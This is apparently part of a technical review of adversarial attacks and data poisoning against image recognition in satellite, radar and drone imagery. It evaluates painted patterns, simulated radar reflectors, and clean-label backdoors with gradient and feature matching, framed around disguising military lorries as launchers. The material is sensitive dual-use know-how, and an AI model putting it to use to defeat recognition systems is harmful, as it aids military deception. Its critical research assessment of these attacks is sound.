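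The test used real paint measurements, but nobody painted the pattern or photographed it from orbit. Du and colleagues had no control over a satellite, and the pattern would have covered 2 by 2 kilometres, though they point out that some airports and solar farms are larger. When they split the same area into four smaller squares, the success rate fell to 38% with the squares close together and 13% with them spread out. A lorry would fill about a twentieth of one pixel in these images.

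The team then gave the detector all 13 bands and designed a new pattern against it, which succeeded in only 4% of the test scenes. Two detectors with larger networks but only three bands failed in 62% and 75% of scenes, so the extra bands seem to explain the lower success rate. Du and colleagues tentatively suggest that it is harder to push 13 bands in the wrong direction at once.

Research on image files suggests the opposite. Xu and colleagues consider attacks more serious for hyperspectral images, which have many narrow bands, partly because each pixel has so many values. In one of their examples, a perturbation with ε = 0.04 reduced a network's overall accuracy to 35.01%. Someone editing a file, unlike someone painting an object, can set each band separately, so every extra band gives them another value to manipulate.

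More bands could still help a clean-label attacker if an analyst labels scenes from ordinary colour pictures while the model also trains on infrared, because the analyst wouldn't see a poison in the infrared. The patterns that resembled hills and desert show that paint can look natural in the visible bands and mislead a detector that also uses infrared. However, they misled a detector that was already trained, and did so at a scale of kilometres.

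### What radar records

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite carries the antenna past the scene, and software combines the successive echoes into one image. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) explains that the sideways movement makes the antenna act like a larger one, which improves the resolution. An echo's delay gives the distance from the radar, called range. Changes in the echoes during the pass give the position along the flight path, called cross-range.

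The finest separation in each direction is about

$$\Delta_{range} = \frac{c}{2B}, \qquad \Delta_{cross} = \frac{c}{4 f_c \sin(\phi_m/2)}$$

where c is the speed of light, B the range of frequencies in the pulse, f_c the central frequency and φ_m the angle through which the radar views the target as it passes. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, give the values for a well-known airborne radar, which work out at 25 cm in range and 31 cm in cross-range. Neither formula contains the height. A radar in orbit can in principle match the resolution of one on an aircraft, which a camera cannot do without a much larger mirror.

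That radar's waves are about 3 cm long. A coat of ordinary paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick and hardly affects them, whatever its colour, so the zigzags on the forty lorries would nearly disappear. The echo depends on material, shape and angle. A flat metal plate tilted away from the radar reflects the pulse in another direction and looks dark, while plates joined at right angles can reflect it straight back and look bright. The ground behind the vehicle, which the pulse doesn't reach, appears as a dark shadow.

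### Simulated reflectors against radar classifiers

Peng and colleagues limited their evasion attack to changes that a small object might cause. They used a standard model that describes a scatterer, meaning any part of an object that returns an echo, with seven numbers: its strength, two coordinates, length, orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. With Θ standing for these numbers for N scatterers, the image they produce is

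$$I(\Theta) = \Big|\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i(f, \phi; \theta_i)\Big]\Big|$$

E_i is the echo of scatterer i at frequency f and angle φ, and the inverse Fourier transform turns the sum of the echoes into an image, I(Θ). The program searches for the Θ that most increases the classifier's loss on x + I(Θ), where x is the original radar image. It can adjust only seven numbers per scatterer, while an unrestricted attack on the same 88 × 88 image can adjust all 7,744 pixel values.

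The original images came from MSTAR, a public collection of airborne radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The vehicles were real, but the program added the scatterers to the image files. Across 1,000 images and eight networks, one scatterer caused an average error rate of 53.7%, two caused 77.1% and three caused 87.2%.

The team then processed the altered images to see which attacks survived. PGD, a standard iterative method, changes every pixel slightly, here by less than one level in 255. DeepFool again makes the smallest change it can. The speckle attack spreads smoothed changes over part of the image.

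| Attack | Errors, no processing | After added noise | After Gaussian blur | After median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated scatterer | 53.7% | 53.7% | 43.0% | 40.1% |
| PGD | 42.4% | 30.2% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| DeepFool | 96.1% | 30.5% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Speckle attack | 80.0% | 79.5% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

The scatterer survived far better than the faint pixel changes. Peng and colleagues conclude that their attack is more robust than those studied before, but in their own results the speckle attack, which changes pixels in a way no object has to produce, scores higher in every column. As with JPEG compression, a change's breadth and smoothness seem to explain its survival better than its physical plausibility does.

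The simulated scatterers can also only brighten the image, whereas real radar echoes can cancel each other. Peng and colleagues argue that adding two images is equivalent to adding two radar signals, because the Fourier transform is linear. This is true of signals that still have their phase, the position of each wave in its cycle, but the images they add contain only strength. Moving a reflector 8 mm towards this radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, enough to turn a bright spot dark where the reflector's echo overlaps the vehicle's.

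The program could also put scatterers in the vehicle's shadow, which was among the regions where they were most effective. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, object that a reflector there would receive hardly any signal and so would barely show. The shadow also moves when the aircraft approaches from another direction. The team, from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, gave the program a score that rewards positions on the vehicle itself.

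The study tested nine classifiers on 100 MSTAR images, again by adding scatterers to the image files. Its method did much better than Peng and colleagues' method after the researchers deleted every scatterer that was not on the vehicle. This comparison is a little unfair because it removes scatterers that the older method relied on. It also doesn't show how much less often the attack succeeds when its scatterers are confined to the vehicle.

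Both methods design new scatterers for each image. A bracket welded to a lorry stays the same while the radar views it from many directions, so it has to work on average across those views, as a coat of paint does. When Peng and colleagues shifted their scatterers slightly after designing them, the attacks stayed effective only within a fairly narrow range of positions. *SAIPAS* (2025) addresses this problem by simulating attacks meant to work from any viewing angle.

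*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) simulates more of the imaging chain. It changes how strongly parts of a three-dimensional model reflect and scatter radar, then computes the echoes and forms the image in the RaySAR simulator. The paper calls earlier scatterer attacks "pseudo physics" because they skip this process. It reports that its attack is over 30% more efficient than digital methods against convolutional networks and over 13% more efficient against transformers, a newer type of network. The target is still simulated, and the attack is on a classifier that has already been trained.

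An attacker preparing a poison would also have to rely on surrogate models. With three scatterers, Peng and colleagues caused an average error rate of 25.7% in networks they had not used in the design, well below the 87.2% in those they had. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which perturbed radar images transferred between models more readily than perturbed optical ones. That does not seem to hold for every method, since PGD's faint changes transferred only 1.27% of the time in Peng and colleagues' tests.

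A defender can train a network on the same simulation. When Peng and colleagues trained one network on images with simulated scatterers, its accuracy against a single scatterer rose from 39.6% to 80.8%, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than a percentage point. Training against PGD, a pixel attack, left accuracy against the scatterer at 39.3%, so a defence built for pixel attacks may do nothing against reflectors.

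### Poisoned radar files

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) includes a training experiment on MSTAR. The researchers changed only background pixels, matching the changes to the vehicle type, apparently without altering any labels. With a single changed pixel, the trained model scored 99.3% on test images altered in the same way but 92.68% on clean ones. With a stronger link between background and class, the scores were 99.86% and 82.18%. The model had partly learned to classify images by the background instead of the vehicle.

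This resembles unlearnable data more than the attack with the lorries, because it lowers general accuracy rather than targeting a chosen vehicle. It also depends on putting the change in the same place in every file, and a reflector beside a lorry would appear in a different pixel each time the aircraft came from a new direction. Still, *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that radar classifiers tend to rely too much on the background, so an attacker might not have to touch the vehicle. The paper's own attack warps finished image files to fool a trained classifier.

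Work on radar backdoors has also used only digital data. The patent *Backdoor attack design and evaluation system and method* describes optimising a trigger and injecting it into images from a radar archive. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) presents a defence for federated learning, in which several parties train one model without sharing their images. Its experiments use two existing collections, MSTAR and OpenSARShip, so no radar had to record a physical trigger.

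Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, blended only the coarse shapes of a trigger picture into each poisoned optical image. A blurry camera could still capture such shapes, but the attack is neither physical nor clean-label, because the trigger covers the whole scene and they also changed the labels.

*Mirage* (2026) presents a clean-label backdoor for lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and records each return as a point in space. The attack starts with random points filling a sphere, adjusts their positions using a surrogate detector, and inserts the cluster into 0.5% of the training scans. The points are added to recorded data, whereas a solid ball would return points only from the side facing the scanner and would block the beam from anything behind it.

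No one appears to have published a test in which they built a reflector, imaged it with radar and trained a model on the images. Such a test would also have to account for how the images are labelled. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) notes that radar images are hard to interpret visually, and proposes a training method for data with wrong labels. An attacker who needs annotators to label a vehicle "lorry" can therefore rely on them less with radar images than with photographs. But an analyst who struggles to recognise the vehicle will probably not notice an extra bracket on it.

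### When several sensors see the same object

Suppose the other side views the forty lorries with both a camera and a radar, and trains one model on the paired images. If the model keeps the camera features f_o and the radar features f_r side by side, the distance between a painted lorry p and the launcher t is

$$\|f(p) - f(t)\|_2^2 = \|f_o(p) - f_o(t)\|_2^2 + \|f_r(p) - f_r(t)\|_2^2$$

Paint can reduce the difference between the two vehicles' camera features but has almost no effect on the difference between their radar features. Even if the camera features matched exactly, the model could still use radar to tell the vehicles apart. The attacker would also need reflectors designed to alter the radar signal without disrupting the paint pattern.

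If each sensor has its own model, a poison could succeed completely against one model and still fail overall. The camera model would label the launcher a lorry, the radar model would label it a launcher, and the disagreement would give someone a reason to check. The attack on the 13-band cloud detector is the best available evidence that fooling more sensors at once is harder, but all its bands came from one satellite, and the attack was evasion rather than poisoning.

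Comparing sensors is probably less useful for screening the training set than for detecting decoys. A painted lorry is a real lorry, so it appears as one in both the photograph and the radar image. A canvas dummy can look convincing in a photograph but return a weak radar echo. A reflector can produce a strong echo where the photograph shows only a bracket.

To detect a poisoned lorry by comparing sensors, the defender would have to compare details of its surface and structure, but these details also differ between sensors for ordinary lorries. A tarpaulin, for example, hides a load from the camera but lets much of the radar signal through. A lorry may also have moved or unloaded between the two images, since two separate satellites seldom see it at nearly the same time.

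## Field trials with printed patterns photographed from above

At least two teams have put full-size printed adversarial patterns on real vehicles and filmed them from above, with results that seem to contradict each other. Du and colleagues cut a detector's confidence that a car was present by up to 80%. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues shot 22 drone videos of a jeep and found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended (*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, 2022). A third team photographed printed patterns next to model aircraft.

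All these trials tested evasion, so they bear on the pixel test and the feature test but not on the training test.

### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues retrained YOLOv3, a detector already trained to find everyday objects, on 20,306 overhead pictures of cars. It reached a mean average precision of 0.50 out of 1 on test pictures, about the same as YOLOv3 achieves on ordinary photographs.

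The researchers ran trials at two sites: a side street, photographed from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park with about 400 spaces, photographed from a drone at 60 metres. At each site they first took several hundred photographs and used most of them to design the patterns. A program pasted a pattern onto the cars in these photographs at roughly the size the print would have there, then randomly varied its size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise. Using full access to the detector's weights, the program adjusted the pattern's colours to lower the highest objectness score in the picture. Each pattern was therefore made for one detector, one site and one camera height.

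One design was the roof panel, which covered about a square metre. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, laid on the ground along three sides of a car. A driver can park between the strips, so nobody has to alter the car.

The team printed the patterns on coated paper, filmed three cars with them, and filmed the same cars without them. They compared the two sets of footage with the objectness score ratio (OSR):

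$$OSR = \frac{(\tilde{s}_1 + \dots + \tilde{s}_\alpha)\,/\,\alpha}{(s_1 + \dots + s_\beta)\,/\,\beta}$$

Here s̃ is the car's objectness score in each of the α frames with the pattern, and s is its score in each of the β frames without it. A ratio of 1 means the pattern had no effect, and a ratio of 0.25 means the average score fell by three quarters.

| Place | Car | Pattern | Conditions | OSR |
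|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 |
| Side street | Grey | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.251 |
| Side street | Grey | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.255 |
| Side street | Grey | Strips | Parked, sun | 0.429 |
| Side street | White | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.286 |
| Side street | White | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.285 |
| Side street | White | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.197 |
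| Side street | White | Strips | Parked, sun | 0.748 |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.509 |
| Car park | Blue | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.208 |
| Car park | White | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.746 |

The ratios range from 0.197 to 0.748, which means reductions of 25% to 80%. Du and colleagues report a maximum reduction of 85%, but no result in their table is that large.

A pattern can lower a car's score without hiding the car from the detector. Du and colleagues show cars in the car park scoring above 0.9 without patterns. If the white car was one of them, a ratio of 0.746 would lower its score to about 0.7 on average, and a detector with the usual threshold of 0.5 would still report it. In their example pictures, two other scores fell to 0.315 and 0.396, so the same detector would miss those cars.

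The number of frames makes the trial look larger than it was, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. At 25 frames per second, the 4,699 frames with patterns in the side street come to about three minutes of video, and the 1,084 in the car park to 43 seconds. The car park also had only one lighting condition for each car. The blue car gave the best result there, but it stood in the shade and had a lower score to begin with, so its colour may have had little effect on the result.

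### No printed control

Anything stuck to a car's roof makes the car look less like the ones a detector was trained to find. Du and colleagues controlled for this in their digital tests by also trying patterns of random colours. These lowered objectness by 29% when placed on roofs in the side street, 22% when placed around cars there, and 51% when placed on roofs in the car park. The optimised patterns lowered it by 71%, 81% and 88% respectively.

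Every printed pattern in the footage was optimised and was compared only with bare cars, so the trial had no printed control. This is a serious gap for the car park, where the printed panels lowered the scores of the white and grey cars by 25% and 49%. A random pattern lowered scores by as much in the digital test of the same place. In the side street, the printed roof panels lowered the scores by 66% to 80%, far more than the 29% for random colours in the digital test, so the optimised design probably caused most of the drop there. The comparison is rough, because printing would presumably weaken a random pattern too.

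Woo and Lee, in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests on the side street with the same type of detector. Mean average precision was 56% for bare cars, 20% with a random roof pattern and 6% with an optimised one, so random colours alone produced nearly three quarters of the optimised pattern's drop. The design mattered much more for objectness, which fell by 73% with the optimised pattern and 29% with random colours, so how strong a pattern appears depends a good deal on the metric.

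Woo and Lee also varied the weight of the smoothness penalty when designing the strips. The strips lowered objectness by 33% with no penalty and by 81% with the best weight. At the highest weight, the strips were almost a single colour but still lowered objectness by 47%, more than twice as much as random colours did. Almost any camera would preserve a nearly plain strip, but such a strip would be of little use to a poisoner, who needs a pattern varied enough to imitate a particular target.

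Woo and Lee's physical results come from the same field trial that Du and colleagues reported. Woo and Lee cite Du and colleagues in the caption of the table, and all eleven ratios are the same. Their totals of 5,225 frames with patterns and 2,126 without also match the sums of Du and colleagues' counts. Since Woo and Lee describe the filming as part of their own study, a reader could easily mistake the results for independent confirmation.

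### Designing for bad weather

Du and colleagues added artificial snow, rain, fog, autumn leaves and changes of sunlight to the photographs while optimising some of their patterns. These patterns were duller and lowered objectness less than those designed without simulated weather. On side-street roofs, the reduction was 60% with simulated weather in the design and 71% without it. Even when the test pictures contained artificial weather, the patterns designed without it lowered objectness more, by 62% compared with 56%.

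Woo and Lee found the same for objectness. They suggest that fog and snow sometimes hide or smooth the pattern, so adjustments that help in one picture do not help in the next. But the patterns designed with simulated weather reduced the detector's mean average precision more in all six comparisons, which covered three placements, with and without weather in the test pictures. For roof patterns on clear pictures, mean average precision fell to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for the patterns designed without weather.

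Du and colleagues' precision results agree with their objectness results, so the evidence on simulated weather is mixed, and all of it is digital. They printed only patterns designed without simulated weather, and the footage covers sun and shade but no rain, snow or fog. These trials did not test whether designing a pattern with simulated haze helps it work in real haze.

### Patterns laid beside the target

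The strips around the car worked better than the roof panel in the digital tests of the side street, but worse in the footage. The grey car, parked in the sun, had a ratio of 0.429 with strips and 0.251 with the roof panel (lower is better). For the white car, the ratios were 0.748 and 0.285.

Woo and Lee attribute the difference to position. In the digital test, the program puts each strip in its exact position. On a real street, small errors in placement, a change in the camera's angle or a shadow can alter how the strips relate to the car, whereas a roof panel moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, but the trial used only two cars, and nobody varied the position of the strips to test it.

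Trials with model aircraft give some further evidence. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) designed square patterns to go on top of an aircraft or just beside it. In one physical test, they photographed the patterns and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in public aerial images. This tested how a camera alters a pattern, but not how the pattern looks when photographed from the air. In another test, they photographed model aircraft with patterns from several angles and distances. They don't give the scale of the models, and they report the results as example pictures, without a success rate to compare with other trials.

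In a later study, *CBA*, the same team (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested printed versions of those older patterns. They photographed 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400, ran 20 detectors on the pictures, and recorded each detector's average confidence over the 18 aircraft, ignoring detections below 0.2. The older patterns had little effect when printed and placed beside the models. The pattern made for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, lowered that detector's average confidence only from 0.996 to 0.968. In the earlier digital test, a pattern in the same position had cut its average precision to 30%.

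The new patterns in *CBA* fill the space around the aircraft, like a mat with a cut-out in the aircraft's shape. They worked much better. Ten of the 20 detectors missed all 18 aircraft when each was tested with a pattern designed against it. The pattern designed on one small detector, YOLOv5n, also hid every aircraft from seven others. It transferred much better than most digital poisons do, although hiding an object is easier than making a trained model confuse it with a chosen target.

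Lian and colleagues also tested their older patterns in the same position and at the same size, and found that these barely changed a detector's predictions. Their main comparison did not include a plain or random mat, and this test is the closest any of these trials comes to a printed control. It suggests that a busy background alone does not hide the aircraft, though they show the result only in example pictures.

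The mats probably succeeded where the strips were weak because they were large and close to the aircraft. A mat is about as large as the aircraft and comes right up to its outline. A full-size aircraft 40 metres long would need a painted area of similar length on the ground beneath it.

An army could in principle do something similar by painting the ground around its lorries. A painted area 20 metres square would cover more than 4,000 pixels in the sharpest commercial satellite images, compared with some 220 for the lorry alone, and the lorry's label would still be correct. But the defender may crop the picture closely around the lorry before training, cutting out most of the paint, and an analyst would certainly see the painted ground.

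Scale models also leave out most of what makes aerial imaging difficult. If the camera is one metre from a 1:400 model aircraft, the geometry matches a view from 400 metres, but the light still crosses only one metre of air. The lens, sensor noise and sunlight don't scale with the model either.

### A jeep in the Californian desert

Hartnett and colleagues chose harder conditions. They hired a drone photographer to follow a jeep around a property in Kern County, California, in bright sun, glare and dust, with trees that sometimes hid part of the vehicle. The drone filmed mostly from 400 feet (about 122 metres), but sometimes while climbing, descending or swooping towards the jeep.

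The researchers attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One had been trained only on everyday photographs. They had retrained the other three on satellite images, pictures taken from aircraft, and pictures of a military vehicle taken by a low-flying drone in the desert. For each version, they designed two patterns, one 160 pixels wide and the other 320.

Their method also had a different aim from that of Du and colleagues. It adjusts the pattern to increase the detector's total error. In practice, the detector reports many false objects within the pattern and can miss real ones nearby. The table shows the digital results for the 160-pixel patterns. Each cell gives mean average precision, then recall, the share of real objects that the detector found.

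| Detector retrained on | No pattern | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Pictures from aircraft | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.49 |
| Pictures from a low drone | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.74 |

In the last row, false detections made precision fall sharply, but recall hardly changed, so the detector still found almost all the vehicles it had found before. The pattern was poor at hiding vehicles even in image files, so printing doesn't explain this limit of the attack. The fourth version, which was not retrained on overhead pictures, scored almost zero with or without patterns.

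Hartnett and colleagues printed patterns up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square on several kinds of paper and on fabric. They fixed some to the jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran all four detectors on the pictures and looked for false detections on the pattern or missing detections nearby. They found neither in any frame. In their examples, the satellite-trained detector still marked the jeep, usually as some kind of truck, and did not detect the pattern on its roof.

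Such a complete failure could have come from a simple mistake, so they checked for one. When they photographed the prints close up with a phone, the detector reported many false objects on both a small print and a 4-foot one. It reported none in a photograph of a white wall. They also pasted a digital pattern into a frame of the desert footage, and it worked there. So the prints could fool the detector in some photographs, and the desert background alone did not stop the attack.

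A phone picture of the jeep with several prints attached is harder to interpret. The prints caused no false detections even though the phone was on or near the ground, so the effect was already absent well below the drone's usual height. Hartnett and colleagues suggest that the difference in scale or lighting was responsible.

### Why one trial worked and the other did not

Scale is probably the main explanation. Hartnett and colleagues designed one pattern on satellite images with 30 cm pixels, where its 160 pixels covered 48 metres of ground. They printed it 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. Du and colleagues designed their roof panel at its printed size, in photographs taken from the height at which they would film it.

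A detector processes pixels, so the pattern's width in pixels matters more than its width on the ground. Hartnett and colleagues do not name their camera. If the width of ground in its frame equalled the drone's altitude, a 4-foot print would have been about 19 pixels wide in ordinary high-definition video from 122 metres. That is less than an eighth of the 160 pixels for which the program had designed the pattern. The drone would have had to descend to about 15 metres for the print to appear 160 pixels wide.

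Their resizing test suggests that even a small mismatch in scale can stop a pattern from working. They pasted a pattern into a satellite image, where it fooled the detector, and then shrank the pattern to 89.5% of its width. It no longer fooled the detector, and it also failed when they resized the background instead. A drone that climbs from 100 to 112 metres shrinks everything below it by about the same amount. They show this on one image and give no rate over many, so the test does not establish 89.5% as a general threshold.

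Expectation over transformation is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but Hartnett and colleagues used it for only one of their patterns. They varied its size at random between half and double, from 80 to 320 pixels, and saw no improvement. On the estimate above, the pattern's size in the view from 122 metres was still far outside that range, so the result does not show that averaging over sizes is useless. Du and colleagues averaged over sizes for all their optimised patterns, using a narrow range around the correct size.

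Scale may not fully explain why the pattern failed. Some of the videos include descents and close views, so the pattern must have appeared at many sizes, yet no frame showed it working. In one close view the detector labelled the jeep a building, and the pattern on its roof still had no visible effect. Glare, dust and the colours of the prints could also have contributed. Du and colleagues used a penalty for unprintable colours, but Hartnett and colleagues mention no such penalty.

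Du and colleagues also had the advantage of designing their patterns on pictures of the actual scene, using 500 photographs of the same car park. Hartnett and colleagues designed all their patterns on pictures from elsewhere. An army could partly copy the successful approach by flying its own drone over its own lorries. It would know the field and the vehicles, but it would have to guess the other side's camera and height, which Du and colleagues controlled.

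The detectors used in the desert trial were poorly matched to the footage. The one trained on satellite images had a mean average precision of only 0.05 on its own test set, where the best competition entry reached 0.28. Hartnett and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that many real users will also rely on lightly retrained models. However, a poor match does not necessarily protect a detector. In simulations by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, any odd paint seemed to disrupt detectors more easily when the pictures were unfamiliar to them.

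The two teams also counted success differently. Du and colleagues measured how far the detector's score fell, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 would count as a partial success. Hartnett and colleagues looked for visible errors in the detector's output, and after the same drop the detector would still draw a box around the car. By Hartnett and colleagues' standard, Du and colleagues' result for the white car in the car park would probably count as a failure too.

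Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was limited. They trained each detector for one to eight hours on a single graphics card, tried one attack method, did not search systematically for better settings, and judged some results by eye. They leave open the possibility that some physical attack could work against some overhead detector. They suspect that even much greater resources would not produce a pattern that works in a wide range of conditions, but they call this a conjecture.

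Their overall conclusion that adversarial examples are not a major threat to overhead imagery for now goes further than the trial supports. The trial shows that a pattern designed at one scale and printed at another can fail completely. This is still discouraging for an attacker planning a painted poison, because the defender can change the scale at any time by flying higher, using another lens or resizing the training images.

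### Pixel sizes in the trials

Software often shrinks a picture before detection, so each pixel the detector processes can cover much more ground than a pixel in the original picture. The details reported for each field trial are not enough to calculate both pixel sizes exactly, but they allow rough estimates.

Du and colleagues name their lenses but don't give sensor sizes. The earlier estimate of 1 cm per pixel in the car park assumes a common pixel spacing on the sensor and applies to still photographs. If the sensor was 24 mm wide, the frame covered 60 metres of ground, and each pixel of ordinary high-definition video covered about 3 cm. In the side street, each pixel could have covered from 0.4 cm in a still to about 3 cm in video, depending on the zoom, or more if the camera was tilted away from vertical.

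Du and colleagues do not say how large the picture was when it entered the detector. Woo and Lee shrank theirs to 256 by 256 pixels. If Du and colleagues did the same with whole frames, each pixel in the car park pictures would have covered about 23 cm, and the roof panel would have been about five pixels by four. This is plausible, because the detector had been trained on pictures with 15 cm pixels and worked well on the new ones.

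| Trial | Distance | Pixel size at capture | Pixel size at the detector's input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, side street | About 40 m | 0.4 to 3 cm | 8 to 25 cm | OSR 0.197 to 0.748 |
| Du and colleagues, car park | 60 m | 1 to 3 cm | About 23 cm | OSR 0.208 to 0.746 |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 122 m | About 6 cm | 6 cm or coarser | No working frame |
| Lian and colleagues (2022) | Scale models | Cannot be estimated | Cannot be estimated | Example pictures only |
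| Lian and colleagues (2023) | Models at 1:400 | Cannot be estimated | Cannot be estimated | 10 of 20 detectors missed every aircraft |

The pixel sizes for the two field trials are estimates based on the assumptions above. If they are roughly right, the detector's input may have had coarser pixels in the attack that worked than in the one that failed. Fine pixels would then matter less than designing the pattern at the size it has in the picture. The estimates may also help explain why the strips were weak in the footage. A 20 cm wide strip would be about one pixel wide at the detector's input, so a small shift could split it between two.

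The length in pixels of each aircraft model in the photographs is missing. At 1:400 scale, a model of a 40-metre aircraft is 10 cm long. It would have to be about 133 pixels long in the photograph to match a satellite image with 30 cm pixels.

Most of the detectors in these trials are also several years old. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and Woo and Lee acknowledge that newer detectors of its kind exist, but they chose it because it outputs objectness directly. Lian and colleagues tested 20 detectors, including a transformer whose average confidence fell from 0.998 to 0.022 with a mat designed against it. Woo and Lee also cite a 2025 study in which Li, Li and others use background patterns against aerial detectors and try to balance the strength of the attack against the area it covers.

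None of these trials used a satellite. Du and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, but their camera was never more than about 60 metres up, while the WorldView-4 satellite orbited about 10,000 times as high.

An input of 23 cm per pixel made by shrinking a sharp drone photograph would be cleaner than a 30 cm image from the best commercial satellites. When software shrinks the photograph from 1 cm to 23 cm per pixel, each new pixel averages about 500 old ones, which removes most of the noise. A satellite records its 30 cm pixels directly, through the whole atmosphere and with more blur.

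Each of the panel's twenty or so pixels at the detector's input would also have its own colour in the drone picture, whereas the whole panel is smaller than one of WorldView-3's colour pixels.

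## Experiments that train a model on the poisoned images

The field trials left every detector's weights unchanged, so they cannot show how training on photographs of a printed pattern would affect a model. That takes a training experiment, in which researchers add the altered pictures to a training set, train a model and count its errors. Many such experiments exist, and some researchers describe their attacks as physical. They usually mean that a real object triggers the fault in the trained model, although they made the poisons by editing image files. Much more rarely, researchers photograph the poison itself and add the photograph to the training set, and only an experiment of this kind would resemble the case of the painted lorries.

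Both kinds exist in face recognition. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, describes how Chen and colleagues (2017) blended a digital picture of sunglasses into training photographs, then fooled the trained model with a person wearing the real pair. Wenger and colleagues (2021) collected 3,205 photographs showing nine real accessories and used them as poisons. Those photographs had false labels, however, so anyone checking them would find the wrong name under a face. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), concludes from this and similar work that real objects often make effective triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. All three vary a great deal in pictures taken from the air.

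### Real triggers, edited training files

Dao, Doan and Wong tried to keep the labels correct. Ten volunteers posed for 9,790 photographs with one of seven triggers and 3,344 without, and the team added photographs of 90 people from PubFig, a public collection of faces. For a second task, they took 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book and 330 with none of these, and combined them with a public collection of photographs of 45 other mammals.

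The attacker wants the model to mistake one person for another whenever the first wears the trigger. In the paper's example, an employee puts on a particular pair of sunglasses and the model identifies him as the chief executive. The poisons are correctly labelled photographs of the chief executive without sunglasses. The attacker changes their pixel values by up to 16 levels so that training on them has the same effect as training on photographs of the employee in sunglasses labelled as the chief executive.

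One way to compute the change is gradient matching, which minimises

$$A = 1 - \frac{\langle g_p,\, g_d\rangle}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_d\|}$$

Here g_p is the direction in which the correctly labelled poisons would push the network's weights, and g_d is the direction in which the falsely labelled trigger photographs would push them. If the two directions are the same, A is 0. Geiping and colleagues used the same idea for a single target image, while Dao and colleagues average over a collection of photographs taken in varied settings and from varied angles.

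Their second method, feature matching, compares averages of features:

$$A = \Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j + \delta_j)\Big\|_2^2$$

The first sum runs over M photographs of the employee in sunglasses and the second over N poisons.

The victim takes a network trained by someone else and retrains either its last layer or all its layers. The poisons make up 10% of the target class in each case, or 26 to 30 pictures. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over three runs. All the rates in it come from testing the retrained model on photographs of the real trigger.

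| Trigger | Layers retrained | Correct label, trigger visible | False label, trigger pasted in | False label, trigger photographed | Correct label, gradient matching | Correct label, feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last | 0.0% | 72.7% | 99.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Sunglasses | All | 0.0% | 17.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | Last | 0.0% | 85.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
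| Fake beard | All | 0.0% | 59.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | Last | 0.0% | 72.6% | 89.9% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Tennis ball | All | 0.1% | 26.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| Phone | Last | 0.0% | 35.0% | 77.9% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Phone | All | 0.0% | 1.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% | 32.2% |

Gradient matching succeeded at least 95% of the time on faces and between 61.5% and 95.1% of the time on animals. Dao and colleagues attribute the gap to position, since sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face, while a tennis ball can appear anywhere in the picture and at any size. A vehicle seen from above falls somewhere between the two, since its outline is predictable but its direction and surroundings are not.

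The animal results are much better than those in an earlier version of the study. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) used 21,238 face images and reported success rates of about 5% to 36% on animals, also with ε at 16. Part of the improvement probably comes from changes that bring the attacker's surrogate models closer to the victim's model. The program now retrains the surrogates on the latest poisons every 750 steps and uses three of them at once. An army cannot easily copy the retraining, because it would have to repaint the lorries to act on each round.

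These rates may also be too high. The program used half of the source class's trigger photographs to design the poisons, and the team measured success on all of them. For the phone with all layers retrained, an overall rate of 61.5% could at the extreme mean 100% on the photographs used in the design and only 23% on the rest. The true gap is probably much smaller, but it can't be calculated from the published average. The attacker also had access to the training data and knew the victim's architecture.

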